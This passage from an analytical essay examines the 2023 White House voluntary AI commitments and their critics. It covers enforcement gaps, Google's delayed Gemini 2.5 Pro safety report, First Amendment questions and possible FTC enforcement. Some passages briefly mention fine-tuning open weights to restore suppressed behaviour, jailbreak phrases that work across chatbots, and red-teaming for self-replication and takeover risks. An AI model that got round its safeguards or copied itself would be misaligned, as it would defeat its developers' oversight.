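The commitments also leave companies free to publish their models' weights, an omission that Paul Scharre called a "gaping hole". Fist told CNAS that this could undermine the other promises, because anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it a little further) to bring back behaviour that the developer had suppressed, such as helping to build a bomb. The developer can't then withdraw the model. Michael Depp, also of CNAS, saw a related problem with the promise to encourage outside reports of flaws. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can fix a reported flaw for every user at once. Users of an open model each have to fix their own copy, and a badly handled report can alert attackers before they do. Ee and O'Brien noted that people who favour open release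 say it makes developers more accountable and lets many more people look for safety problems. Scharre's example was Meta's Llama 2, which the scope clause already excluded because Meta had released it before the announcement.

### Too much attention to catastrophe, or too little

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thought the promises focused on the wrong dangers. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, she objected to two of the five areas that red-teamers had to examine: a model's use of tools and other systems, and its ability to copy itself. She said this did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected it came from hype about artificial general intelligence and a fantasy in which a language model becomes sentient or autonomous and takes over.

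People who feared such a takeover were also disappointed. Several complained in online discussions that the promises did not limit how capable models could become or how fast companies could develop them. One had most wanted public commitments to slow down, and worried that the eighth promise instead committed companies to building frontier systems. Others were more positive. One commenter thought the item on self-replication was important because it might foreshadow regulation, and another pointed out that AI for detecting cancer need not involve a dangerous general-purpose agent.

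The Center for AI Safety supported the commitments as a precedent for cooperation and for binding law, but noted that companies had not promised to hold back a model that crossed a "red line" of dangerous capabilities.

Bender had a point about self-replication, which had not harmed anyone. Her case against the item on tool use was weaker even at the time. Withers told CNAS that researchers had already built a system on GPT-4 that could design, plan and carry out complex scientific experiments, including some that involved synthesising chemical weapons. A developer could want to know what a model can do when it controls laboratory equipment without believing in sentient machines. The list also included bias and discrimination, so it covered present risks as well as speculative ones, although a small testing team might have had to choose between them.

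The people who wanted a slowdown were right that no promise limits the size, abilities or number of new models. The eighth promise probably adds little pressure to build them, though, because it commits companies to "support research and development" of helpful frontier systems without setting an amount or a date. A company could slow down considerably and still keep that promise.

Bender also guessed that Nvidia and IBM might have been absent in July partly because they were less prone to this kind of hype. Both signed in September. The text they accepted still listed self-replication and tool use, but only "where relevant" to the model.

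### How people received the September signatories

The second announcement was a smaller event. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients convened the eight companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The technology news site OODA Loop saw the addition of IBM, Palantir and Stability AI as a sign that the pledge had spread beyond heavyweights such as Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

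Gizmodo was less impressed, calling the agreements vague and "relatively shallow" and complaining that they still didn't mention sharing what was in the training data. It also drew attention to Palantir, a data analytics company known for its ties to spy agencies and militaries. The commitments place no limits on surveillance or military use, so Palantir could sign without changing that side of its business.

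Adobe, which makes Photoshop and was one of the new signatories, urged the other companies to support the FAIR Act, a proposed bill to protect people's rights to their own digital likenesses, according to Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023). The promises left out this subject. The bill would help a performer whose face or voice someone had copied, which is a different problem from the use of artists' work in training.

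The September scope clause poorly fits the signatories that built few or no models. A company that has never produced a generative model has no best model of its own for a new one to surpass, so the five promises about models require nothing of it until it builds one. If it sells software that runs on another company's model, only that other company's promises could cover the model.

This limits how far the second round answered Venkatasubramanian's complaint. Some of the new signatories put AI into offices, government agencies and hospitals, so they have a good deal of influence over how it affects people. But the White House asked them to make promises written for model developers, which did not require them to test the products they sold to those customers.

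## The complaint that the companies helped write promises no one would check

Even where a promise clearly covered a model, nobody was responsible for checking whether the company kept it. Critics raised this on the day of the July announcement. Some also disliked that the White House had negotiated the promises with the companies it wanted to restrain. The two complaints are linked, since a company that helps draft a promise has little reason to ask for someone to check it.

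### No monitor, deadline or penalty

In the detailed text, the White House named no official, agency or outside body to monitor the companies, set no dates and attached no penalty to a broken promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only the promise to publish reports requires companies to tell the public what they have done. Those reports are about models, so a signatory could publish an excellent report on every new model without saying whether it had set up the insider threat programme it promised.

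The White House could not give a timeline for companies to report on their own progress or for outsiders to check it, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). Chief of staff Jeff Zients told NPR that the administration would "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but that it also needed legislation. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), which carried the interview, found no exact outline of how enforcement would work. The most likely tool was existing consumer protection law, which the commitments don't mention.

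Groups that agree on little else made this complaint. Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, said in an EPIC statement (2023) that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". She presented this as the administration's view too, and asked Congress and federal regulators for enforceable rules. Three days later, EPIC added in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had not described any way to hold the companies accountable.

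James Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, praised Biden's leadership but doubted the companies. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), he said history suggested that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". His main example was social media, where he thought companies had offered "lip service" for a decade while putting profits first. Biden also cited social media at the July event, as proof that powerful technology can do harm without safeguards and that the country needed them early. Steyer saw it as a reason not to rely on companies to supply those safeguards. He didn't name a particular pledge that a company had broken, so his statement is a reasonable warning but offers little evidence.

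Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the commitments "toothless". He said in Daily Caller News Foundation's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech* that he saw no sign of enforcement and expected everything to "continue on essentially as normal". Not everyone who thought the promises were weak wanted stronger rules. Fitzgerald and Steyer did, but Charles Sauer, the president of the Market Institute, complained in the same article that the government was pushing the companies around, and wanted a "separation of tech and state".

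Several people who welcomed the commitments also wanted enforceable measures. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the commitments "a welcome step" but asked for "enforceable accountability measures", Common Dreams (2023) reported. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern business school, quoted by VentureBeat, called them an important first step and said Congress had to legislate promptly because nobody could enforce them.

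Tim Fist made a more practical request, telling CNAS that he would like the promises paired with ways for companies to prove they had kept them, especially in security. This would help honest companies as well as expose careless ones. A company that guards its model weights well can't prove it by publishing its security plans, because thieves could use them. But it could hire specialists to try to steal the weights and let them announce whether they succeeded.

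A voluntary scheme can include inspection, because companies can volunteer to be inspected. A team that compiled a database of 634 soft law programmes on AI (standards and pledges that guide conduct without being legally binding) found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure they delivered. The White House commitments were therefore fairly typical in lacking one, but about a third of the programmes did have one. The team wrote in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that soft law worked better when it had a credible indirect means of enforcement and when people saw it as legitimate.

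### Who was in the room

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, doubted the legitimacy of the process. "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough," she said in the Associated Press's report on the announcement. NTD's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, and Other Tech Firms Agree to AI Safeguards* (2023) carried a longer version of her statement. She wanted a much wider public debate because it would raise the issues most likely to affect the companies' business models, on which they would almost certainly not make voluntary commitments.

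The lack of any promise on training data or artists' pay fits her prediction. But the White House had chosen to focus on safety and security, and may never have asked for such promises. Outsiders can't tell from the finished text which requests the companies refused.

Emily Bender told Tech Brew that "we really shouldn't have the government compromising with companies" and that the government should act in the public interest and regulate. She thought the promises might be vague because they had to be worded in ways the companies would accept. Brandie Nonnecke, who defended the commitments elsewhere, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded".

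Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, took a milder position. She told NPR that the government should invite corporate leaders into the conversation but not let them lead it, and that it should also include people without a profit motive. Axios noted that the administration was holding talks with some companies that it was also investigating for alleged antitrust or privacy abuses.

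Biden also met experts and researchers in San Francisco in June, and Vice President Harris discussed AI's risks with consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders in July. The July fact sheet mentions both meetings but doesn't connect either to the wording of the commitments. By this account, the White House consulted twenty governments, including Kenya's, on the commitments, but may not have given American trade unions a chance to comment.

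Before a federal agency makes a binding rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites public comment. The White House could have done the same for the eight promises, with a comment period of a few weeks. EPIC could then have asked who would monitor the promises, and artists could have asked about training data. The companies might still have refused to change anything, but the public would have known which changes they rejected.

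Bender herself thought the White House might have felt stymied by a divided Congress, which would help explain the government's weak position. A president can't pass a law alone, and to get promises from companies without one, an administration has to offer terms they will accept. This is a good explanation for bargaining with the companies but a weaker one for leaving other groups out, since the White House could have shown them a draft without giving them a veto.

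Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection, thought that getting the companies together was itself an achievement. Claims Journal (2023) quoted him as saying that the field was "supercompetitive" and that the companies would not have come together otherwise. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had criticised the promises as too narrow, was kinder about how the White House had produced them. "On process, there's good stuff here", he wrote, according to Common Dreams, but he called the content "a bit of a mixed bag".

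Some critics went beyond the evidence. Denton said it was "very obvious" that the companies were "calling the shots". The same article noted that Microsoft's chief technology officer had hosted a fundraiser for Biden a month before the announcement. The fundraiser shows that Microsoft had access to the president, but not that it dictated any of the promises. Sauer's description of the government "strong-arming" the companies is hard to reconcile with Denton's account, and with promises that required so little of the companies.

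Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that big companies like this kind of agreement because they can shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers have no say. The commitments could hardly have hurt newcomers directly, since they didn't bind start-ups that hadn't signed and required little of one that signed in July until it built a model better than GPT-4. But if Congress later turned the promises into law, a small company might struggle to pay for tests that Google could easily afford. O'Brien and Miller reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was already supporting a licensing regime for highly capable models.

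The White House did at least publish the finished promises, so anyone could read and criticise them. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, has since complained about a newer White House AI framework that isn't public. She said people could not scrutinise the tests companies had to meet, or see who was helping to shape the framework.

### The repairs proposed by Morar and Trivedi

Morar and Trivedi wanted to improve the commitments without waiting for Congress. Five days after the announcement they proposed several additions, each of which would fill a gap in the detailed text:

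| Proposal | What the detailed text provides | What the proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| A standing role for civil society | Engagement "as appropriate" in the work on information sharing | Advocates and academics helping to set standards throughout a product's development |
| Target dates | None | Dates for trial and public versions of watermarks, and for public reports |
| Interim reports | Reports on significant new models | Reports on a company's progress in keeping its promises |
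| Independent audits | Outside experts who test models | Outsiders who check the company's own conduct |
| Agreed consequences | None | Penalties that companies and civil society define and enforce together |

The first proposal comes closest to answering Kak. Morar and Trivedi were surprised that the promises under the heading of trust gave civil society no role, because they considered consultation essential there. Without it, advocacy groups could only react to reports after companies had published them. They admitted that consultation might slow things down, but expected it to produce more credible standards, which Congress could later use. They did not explain who would choose the groups. EPIC and the Market Institute would give very different advice, and a company allowed to pick its own advisers could pick agreeable ones.

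Interim reports would help with the promises that otherwise produce no paperwork, such as those on research and security. Wang and colleagues later made a similar proposal. Six months after making commitments, companies would publish a report on what they had done about each one. Wang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the promises had led companies to change anything. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the steps it has taken to meet them.

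A company's own account isn't always reliable, though, which is why audits are needed. Salesforce credited itself with encouraging outsiders to report flaws because it ran a bug bounty programme. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit, since Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. An auditor could have settled this by asking. The outside experts in the red-teaming promise find out what a model can do, while an auditor would check whether the company had given them enough time and what it did with their results.

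The proposal on consequences is the weakest. Morar and Trivedi named no particular penalty. Companies and civil society groups might agree to publish a finding that a member had broken its promise, or to expel it from an industry forum, but a company that disliked the penalty could leave. To get around this, the legal scholar Gary Marchant suggests in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that bodies such as insurance companies could enforce soft law indirectly. An insurer could charge a developer more for failing an audit, and the developer could not escape the higher price by leaving a forum. Morar and Trivedi wrote that better voluntary promises would be no substitute for legislation.

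### Whether publicity could discipline the companies

Defenders of voluntary promises reply that a company that makes a promise at the White House gives journalists, rivals and unhappy employees a standard to hold it to. If the company breaks the promise, they can say so, and it may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of lawmakers. Defenders argue that a company that expects this will keep its promise even without inspections. Nonnecke made part of this argument when she wrote that the commitments would help auditors and researchers scrutinise AI systems, but she also warned that companies had financial reasons to write flattering reports about themselves.

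Public criticism can hold companies to their promises only if outsiders can see a breach, some of them are paying attention, and the company suffers enough from the criticism to care. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published the reports it promised.

Outsiders were checking, and they noticed within weeks when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in late March 2025. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, compared the release with the wording of the 2023 promise and concluded that Google had broken it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reached much the same view in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April, judging that the promise almost certainly covered the model.

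Google told Fortune on 2 April that a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming". It published six pages about three weeks after the model's release. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the report "meager" and noted that it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised to publish a fuller report when it released the final version of the model.

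The longer report appeared in late June. Two months later, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a "breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Their complaint concerned a similar pledge Google made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, not the White House commitments. In April, Google had not answered when Fortune asked whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. After the letter, a spokesperson said the institute had tested it.

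Publicity therefore probably had some effect, although Google might have published both reports anyway. But the public still had no report when the model was released, which was when people deciding whether to use it most needed one. The lack of a deadline in the detailed text and Google's description of the model as a "preview" made the delay easier to defend. Outsiders could see that the report was missing but not why. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the model reached all users. Only the first would mean that Google had released the model before it knew how dangerous it was.

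The damage to Google's reputation was also limited because its rivals were doing similar things, so a customer who wanted to punish it for poor reporting would have had trouble finding a large competitor with a clean record. OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. OpenAI published no safety report at all for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Whether that broke the promise depends on how one reads the disputed word "current" in the scope clause, because GPT-4.1 was better than the models of July 2023 but weaker than OpenAI's best.

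Outsiders have far less evidence about whether companies keep their promise to protect model weights. They can't see who has access to the weights or whether the company would notice an employee copying them. By the end of 2024, most of the sixteen signatories had published too little for Wang and colleagues to give them any credit on this promise. Some of those companies may guard their weights very well and sensibly keep quiet about it, while others may be careless. Outsiders can't tell which are which, so how well these companies guard their weights can't affect their reputations.

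A theft at OpenAI shows that a company can keep a security failure from the public for more than a year. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal staff forum and stole details about the design of the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the police, because they did not think a foreign government was involved. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024).

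OpenAI didn't break its promise on model weights. The theft happened before the company made the commitments, and the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. But when OpenAI promised in July 2023 to guard its weights against outsiders and insiders, its executives knew about a recent break-in and the public did not, so people judging the promise lacked a relevant fact.

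In the same week as that revelation, OpenAI had a security problem that anyone with the app could check. On 2 July 2024 an engineer pointed out publicly that the ChatGPT app for Mac computers stored users' conversations unencrypted, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time Fortune (2024) reported on it that week. Publicity worked within days on this flaw, but it had no chance to work on the other problem for over a year because only insiders knew about it. The comparison is rough, since the app's flaw was much easier to fix than a company's whole approach to security.

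Employees can sometimes take the place of outside observers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, said the company fired him after he raised security concerns with the board. OpenAI denied this. Whoever is right, an employee thinking of speaking up about weak security has to consider the risk of being fired.

Companies still have a commercial reason to guard the weights, but a company loses only its own investment if someone steals them. If the thief uses the model to attack hospitals' computers, other people are harmed, so the level of security that makes commercial sense may be lower than the public would want. The most useful addition to this promise would be an independent audit of the kind Morar and Trivedi proposed, in which the auditor publishes a verdict and keeps the details private. The promise of public reports needed a simpler fix. If the White House had asked for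 each report on the day the model was released, Google would have found it much harder to maintain in April 2025 that it had kept its word.

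## The defence of the promises as a fast first step

Defenders of the commitments argued that the White House could get the promises quickly, and from the companies that mattered most. Some added that companies might volunteer things a law could not make them do. Few defenders thought eight unenforceable promises were enough.

### Speed

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called the promises "a bridge to where we need to go". He told CNN that officials had pushed to move quickly because AI was advancing faster than anything they had seen before (Diamond, 2023, *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*). The promises would give industry and government time to learn how to make AI safe. Reed expected outside red-teaming to "help pave the way for government oversight", and a regulator or licensing body might eventually take over the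 tests.

Chief of staff Jeff Zients said one lesson from social media was that "we've got to move fast", according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). He wanted legislation as well as the promises, so that the government could hire experts, hold companies accountable and make the new practices last.

The talks with the companies began in May and ended in July. The law firm DWT expected any binding rules to take much longer. The firm wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the promises provided "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. Paul Scharre told CNAS that they were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation.

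The European Union's experience supports Reed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and in July 2023 Tech Brew still expected it to pass only by the end of the year. Binding rules can be quicker, as they were in China. Quartz reported that China issued rules for generative AI the week before the White House announcement, after publishing a draft in April. That took about as long as the White House talks. But the EU is a closer comparison, because the Chinese government did not have to get a bill through a divided Congress.

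In a statement published by the Washington think tank ITIF, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of its Center for Data Innovation argued more generally that governments can create and refine soft law much faster than statutes. This matters because AI changes quickly, and a law written for one generation of models may suit the next one poorly.

The September round tests their claim about refining. Within eight weeks the White House had a second text, which covered some models that the July text left out. But the new text also loosened the promises in places, and the White House mentioned no change in its September announcement for the seven July companies, whose promises most needed the wider scope. So officials and companies can revise soft law quickly, but they can also weaken it quickly, without a vote or a public comment period.

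Castro and Omaar also wanted the Biden administration to persuade the EU to follow its example and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the AI Act. They hoped that, at least in Europe, promises like these could take the place of binding rules, whereas Reed defended the promises because he wanted binding rules to follow them.

### Reach

Tim Fist of CNAS considered the promises "a meaningful development" because the seven July signatories included most of the companies able to build a frontier model. A handful of signatures therefore covered most of the companies where a dangerous new ability was likely to appear first.

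Usama Fayyad, who runs Northeastern University's AI institute, told the university that the seven companies were only a small part of the field and that he would prefer requirements to pledges. His complaint does not refute Fist, who was writing only about the frontier. But the group of companies at the frontier changes, and a voluntary promise covers only those that sign. Elon Musk's company xAI became a major developer after 2023 and is not among the sixteen signatories. A statute would have applied to xAI once it built a covered model.

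The promises also had limited reach abroad. The White House had talked with other governments, but Michael Depp of CNAS found it "conspicuous" that other countries had not yet moved further towards similar commitments.

### Nonnecke's legal argument

Brandie Nonnecke argued that voluntary promises might survive where a law would not. American courts have long held that the First Amendment protects the freedom not to speak. Nonnecke warned that a law forcing AI companies to make data and models public could face a challenge on these grounds and get stuck in court for a long time. Voluntary disclosure avoids this problem because no law compels it.

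Her precedent was *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states. Maryland had passed a law on online political advertising after Russians used social media to interfere in the 2016 election. The law applied to websites that sold political ads and had at least 100,000 visitors a month, so it covered local newspapers as well as Facebook. Within 48 hours of a sale, a website had to post the buyer's identity, the names of the people who controlled the buyer, and the price. It also had to keep records for state officials, including a copy of the ad and a description of its intended audience. If a website didn't comply, the state could ask a court to order the ad's removal, and anyone who defied the order could face criminal penalties.

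The Washington Post, The Baltimore Sun and several other publishers sued, and the judges sided with them. The law singled out political speech, which has the strongest protection, and forced newspapers to publish things they might rather leave out. Maryland replied that it wanted only a line or two of facts, but the judges answered that the First Amendment protects people from having to state facts as well as opinions.

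They were also troubled that Maryland had put the burden on websites instead of on the people buying the ads. A candidate who wants to win will usually put up with some paperwork, but a website can sell its space to other advertisers. Google had already stopped taking political ads in the state.

The Fourth Circuit then applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a law to have a "substantial relation" to an important public interest. The law failed this test because the Russian operatives had relied mostly on unpaid posts, which it did not cover, and Maryland could not identify any foreign-bought political ad that had run on a news site.

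The court upheld a preliminary order that stopped Maryland from enforcing the rules for websites against these particular publishers. It expressly declined to decide what the state could require of social media companies. Nonnecke wrote that the court struck the law down, which overstates the ruling.

A law requiring AI companies to publish safety reports would resemble Maryland's in compelling statements of fact, but it would differ in most other ways:

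| Point | Maryland's law | A law requiring AI safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Political ads | A commercial product |
| Who publishes | Newspapers and other websites, about their advertisers | Developers, about their own models |
| How to avoid the duty | Stop selling political ads, often at little cost | Stop releasing models, at enormous cost |
| Connection to the harm | Weak, since the operatives mostly used unpaid posts | Close, if companies must report tests for that harm |

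The precedent is also of little use against laws that don't require disclosure. If Congress ordered companies to red-team their models or guard their model weights, it would mainly be regulating conduct rather than speech.

Nonnecke also credited the companies with more than they had promised, writing that they would invest in tools to give auditors and researchers access to data and models. The only such tools in the detailed text are for identifying a company's own AI-generated content. The promises avoided a First Amendment dispute partly because they left out access to data and models, the kind of access most likely to cause one.

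A court has since considered a disclosure law for AI companies, California's AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post information about their training data, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets. xAI sued in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, arguing that the law compelled speech and that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation. The trade-secret argument resembles Nonnecke's second worry, about protecting companies' proprietary assets.

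In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continued, as the title of The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) indicates. But Lawfare reported that he examined the law more closely than courts have traditionally examined disclosure rules for businesses, and cautioned that xAI might still win as the case developed. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief opposing xAI, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products.

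According to a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research organisation, AI transparency laws remain viable, but the outcome of a legal challenge has become harder to predict. Nonnecke correctly expected a disclosure law to be challenged in court. But AB 2013 stayed in force after the first ruling, and it requires companies to publish information that the 2023 promises did not cover.

### Cooperation and the Frontier Model Forum

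Nonnecke's other main argument was about the promise to share information. AI companies compete fiercely and keep secrets, she wrote, but their systems often have the same weaknesses. For example, a phrase that gets round one chatbot's safeguards may also work on a rival's. A company that hears about it early can fix the problem before many people exploit it. Without an agreement to share, each company has some reason to keep quiet, because admitting a weakness could embarrass it and help its competitors.

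Antitrust law could also discourage cooperation. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact to delay releasing a powerful model could look like an agreement to limit supply, even if the companies' only motive was safety. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease this worry.

It could reassure company lawyers but gave no legal protection, since neither detailed text offers an exemption from antitrust law. Companies could probably warn one another about a new attack with little risk, but agreeing to hold back products would still have been much riskier.

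Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, a joint announcement with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 26 July, set out the four companies' plans for the Forum. It would identify good safety practices, support safety research and set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. The founders planned to begin the research with a public library of tests for frontier models. They also promised an advisory board and said they would consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design.

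The announcement closely follows the commitments and gives the same three examples of society's greatest challenges as the eighth commitment, in the same words. The founders probably prepared the announcement and the commitments together, or at least wrote the announcement with the commitments in front of them.

The Forum required members to develop and deploy frontier models, which it defined as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this rule excluded every company that day, because any model a company had already deployed was an existing model. Ee and O'Brien thought that Amazon, Meta and Inflection, which were not founding members, might still share information in a more limited way.

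Fortune reporter Paolo Confino was suspicious of the new body. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), he described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby" and as an effort to craft new regulations. The founders did plan to work with policymakers, but their announcement proposed no particular law. They could still influence regulation without lobbying in the usual sense, by writing standard tests for frontier models that a regulator later adopted and applied to them.

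### Nonnecke's two judgements

Nonnecke had raised that concern on 25 July, when Tech Brew quoted her as a sceptic. She called it "the elephant in the room" that the United States kept using voluntary measures while the EU was about to pass a comprehensive law. The reporter wrote that neither Nonnecke nor Emily Bender expected much from the commitments. Six days later, Nonnecke published the essay calling them a "game changer".

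The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because she was making different comparisons. On 25 July she compared the promises with European law. In the essay she compared them with what American politics would allow. She admitted there that people could easily criticise them as too weak, vague and late, but wrote that they "may well be the strongest possible steps" in the United States. Both times she saw the FTC as a useful regulator, and in the essay she argued that the companies' test records could give it evidence.

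She also cited technology companies' cuts to their trust and safety teams in both arguments, on 25 July as a reason to doubt their promises and on 31 July as a reason the promises had come at a good time. Both points are reasonable, since a company that has just cut its safety staff is a less reliable partner and needs more pressure.

Calling the agreement a game changer still conflicts somewhat with expecting little from it. The Forum's launch on 26 July may have made her more hopeful, as she cited it in the essay as a sign that companies understood the need to cooperate. But her arguments support a more modest claim, that the promises were useful and might have been the best available.

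### The companies' own defence

Company executives praised the promises too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in the company's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) that the White House, by moving quickly, had created a foundation for keeping AI's benefits ahead of its risks. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in the company's *Moving AI governance forward* that the promises contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws.

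The announcement let these companies appear responsible beside the president while governments were deciding how strictly to regulate them, and they gave up little in return. Their praise is therefore weak evidence that the promises were good.

Inflection AI was more modest in *The precautionary principle* (2023), calling the announcement "a small but positive first step" and hoping it would lead to comprehensive regulation. The company also wanted a legal ban on using AI chatbots in electioneering, which would have restricted its own product but probably not lost it much business.

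Microsoft's additional promises are more informative than its praise because they show that at least one of the seven companies was willing to promise more than the common text required. On the same day, Microsoft committed to applying the government's AI Risk Management Framework broadly across the company and to supporting a national registry of high-risk AI systems.

### Mixed verdicts from Northeastern

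The academics Northeastern University interviewed had less to gain, and several liked parts of the deal. Christo Wilson welcomed outside testing but wanted to see whether the companies followed through meaningfully. He was puzzled by watermarking, which he said had never deterred copyright infringement. David Lazer wanted people outside the industry to be able to audit companies and track what they were developing, but he didn't say whether he approved of the promises.

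Raman Chandrasekar doubted that self-regulation would work with "billions at stake". He wanted something like the agencies that oversee medicines and car safety, with meaningful penalties. Walid Saba thought there was probably no harm in asking companies to watermark images, but he was suspicious of regulating AI at all, which he compared to regulating the philosophy of mind. That comparison doesn't work well for a commercial product with millions of users.

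Beth Noveck called the promises a step in the right direction but also a "wasted opportunity", because the companies "could easily have been asked" to involve citizens in developing their systems.

### Better than nothing, or the best available

Noveck's two remarks concern different questions, one of which is whether the promises were better than doing nothing. They probably were, unless they made Congress less likely to act. They gave the public a new written standard and covered most of the companies then building frontier models.

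The White House could have sought stronger promises, but defenders mostly compared the ones it got with a statute, which Congress was not about to pass. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* noted that no particular outside group had to approve a model before release, and that companies only had to report risks such as bias, not eliminate them. Zients himself asked how fast companies would get watermarking in place, but the text contains no date.

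The companies might have refused to go further. Reed said he had urged them throughout the talks to make the promises "as robust as possible", and outsiders don't know what they turned down. Holding out for stronger promises could also have delayed the announcement or led a company not to sign.

Haste is a fair excuse for some of the gaps in the July commitments, but a weaker one for those in the September commitments. By then the White House had read several weeks of criticism and was reopening the text anyway, but it still set no deadlines and appointed no one to check whether the companies kept their promises.

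## Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the promises

The White House appointed no one to check whether companies kept the commitments, but some lawyers thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could act against a company that broke them. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises something and doesn't do it may have deceived its customers. More than three years after the companies made the commitments, no regulator is known to have sued a company for breaking them, so no court has tested the idea.

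### The argument for enforcement

The law firm Kelley Drye made the argument most fully in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), published four days after the July announcement. It told people who wanted enforceable measures that the FTC could already enforce these promises.

Senior officials from all seven companies publicly agreed to the eight promises at the White House. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also wrote about them on their own websites, where customers could read them. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the company made it in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. That includes a promise to follow a voluntary code. On this view, companies did not have to make the commitments, but the FTC could act against any that made them and then ignored them.

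Kelley Drye agreed with the critics that many of the promises were vague and that some were not new. But the firm thought at least some were specific enough to enforce immediately, such as those to test models for the listed risks and to report what the models can and cannot do. It said the FTC could find ways to enforce the commitments "and probably will".

DWT made the same argument that month, more cautiously. It wrote that breaking the commitments "could expose" a company to action under Section 5, and noted that the FTC had said it would watch what generative AI companies told the public.

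In a January 2024 post, the FTC warned that companies selling access to AI models might be liable if they broke their privacy commitments to users and customers. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the agency said this applied "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". That supports Kelley Drye's view that a promise need not appear in a contract or an advertisement. But the warning was about promises to customers, whereas the companies had made the 2023 commitments to the White House.

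Nonnecke added that to keep their promises on testing and reporting, companies would have to produce many documents about their procedures and findings, which could give the FTC "critical evidence" for its oversight. For example, a company might advertise a chatbot as a safe source of health information after its own testers found that it often gave dangerous medical advice. The FTC could use the test results to show that the advertisement was false, even if the company had kept all eight promises.

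### The legal test for deception

In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) explained what it looks for in a deception case:

- a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers
- consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances
- a claim or omission that is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people decide or do about a product

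The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company actually misled anyone. It judges a claim by its overall impression (the "net impression") rather than phrase by phrase. A false headline may still be deceptive even if the small print is accurate, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

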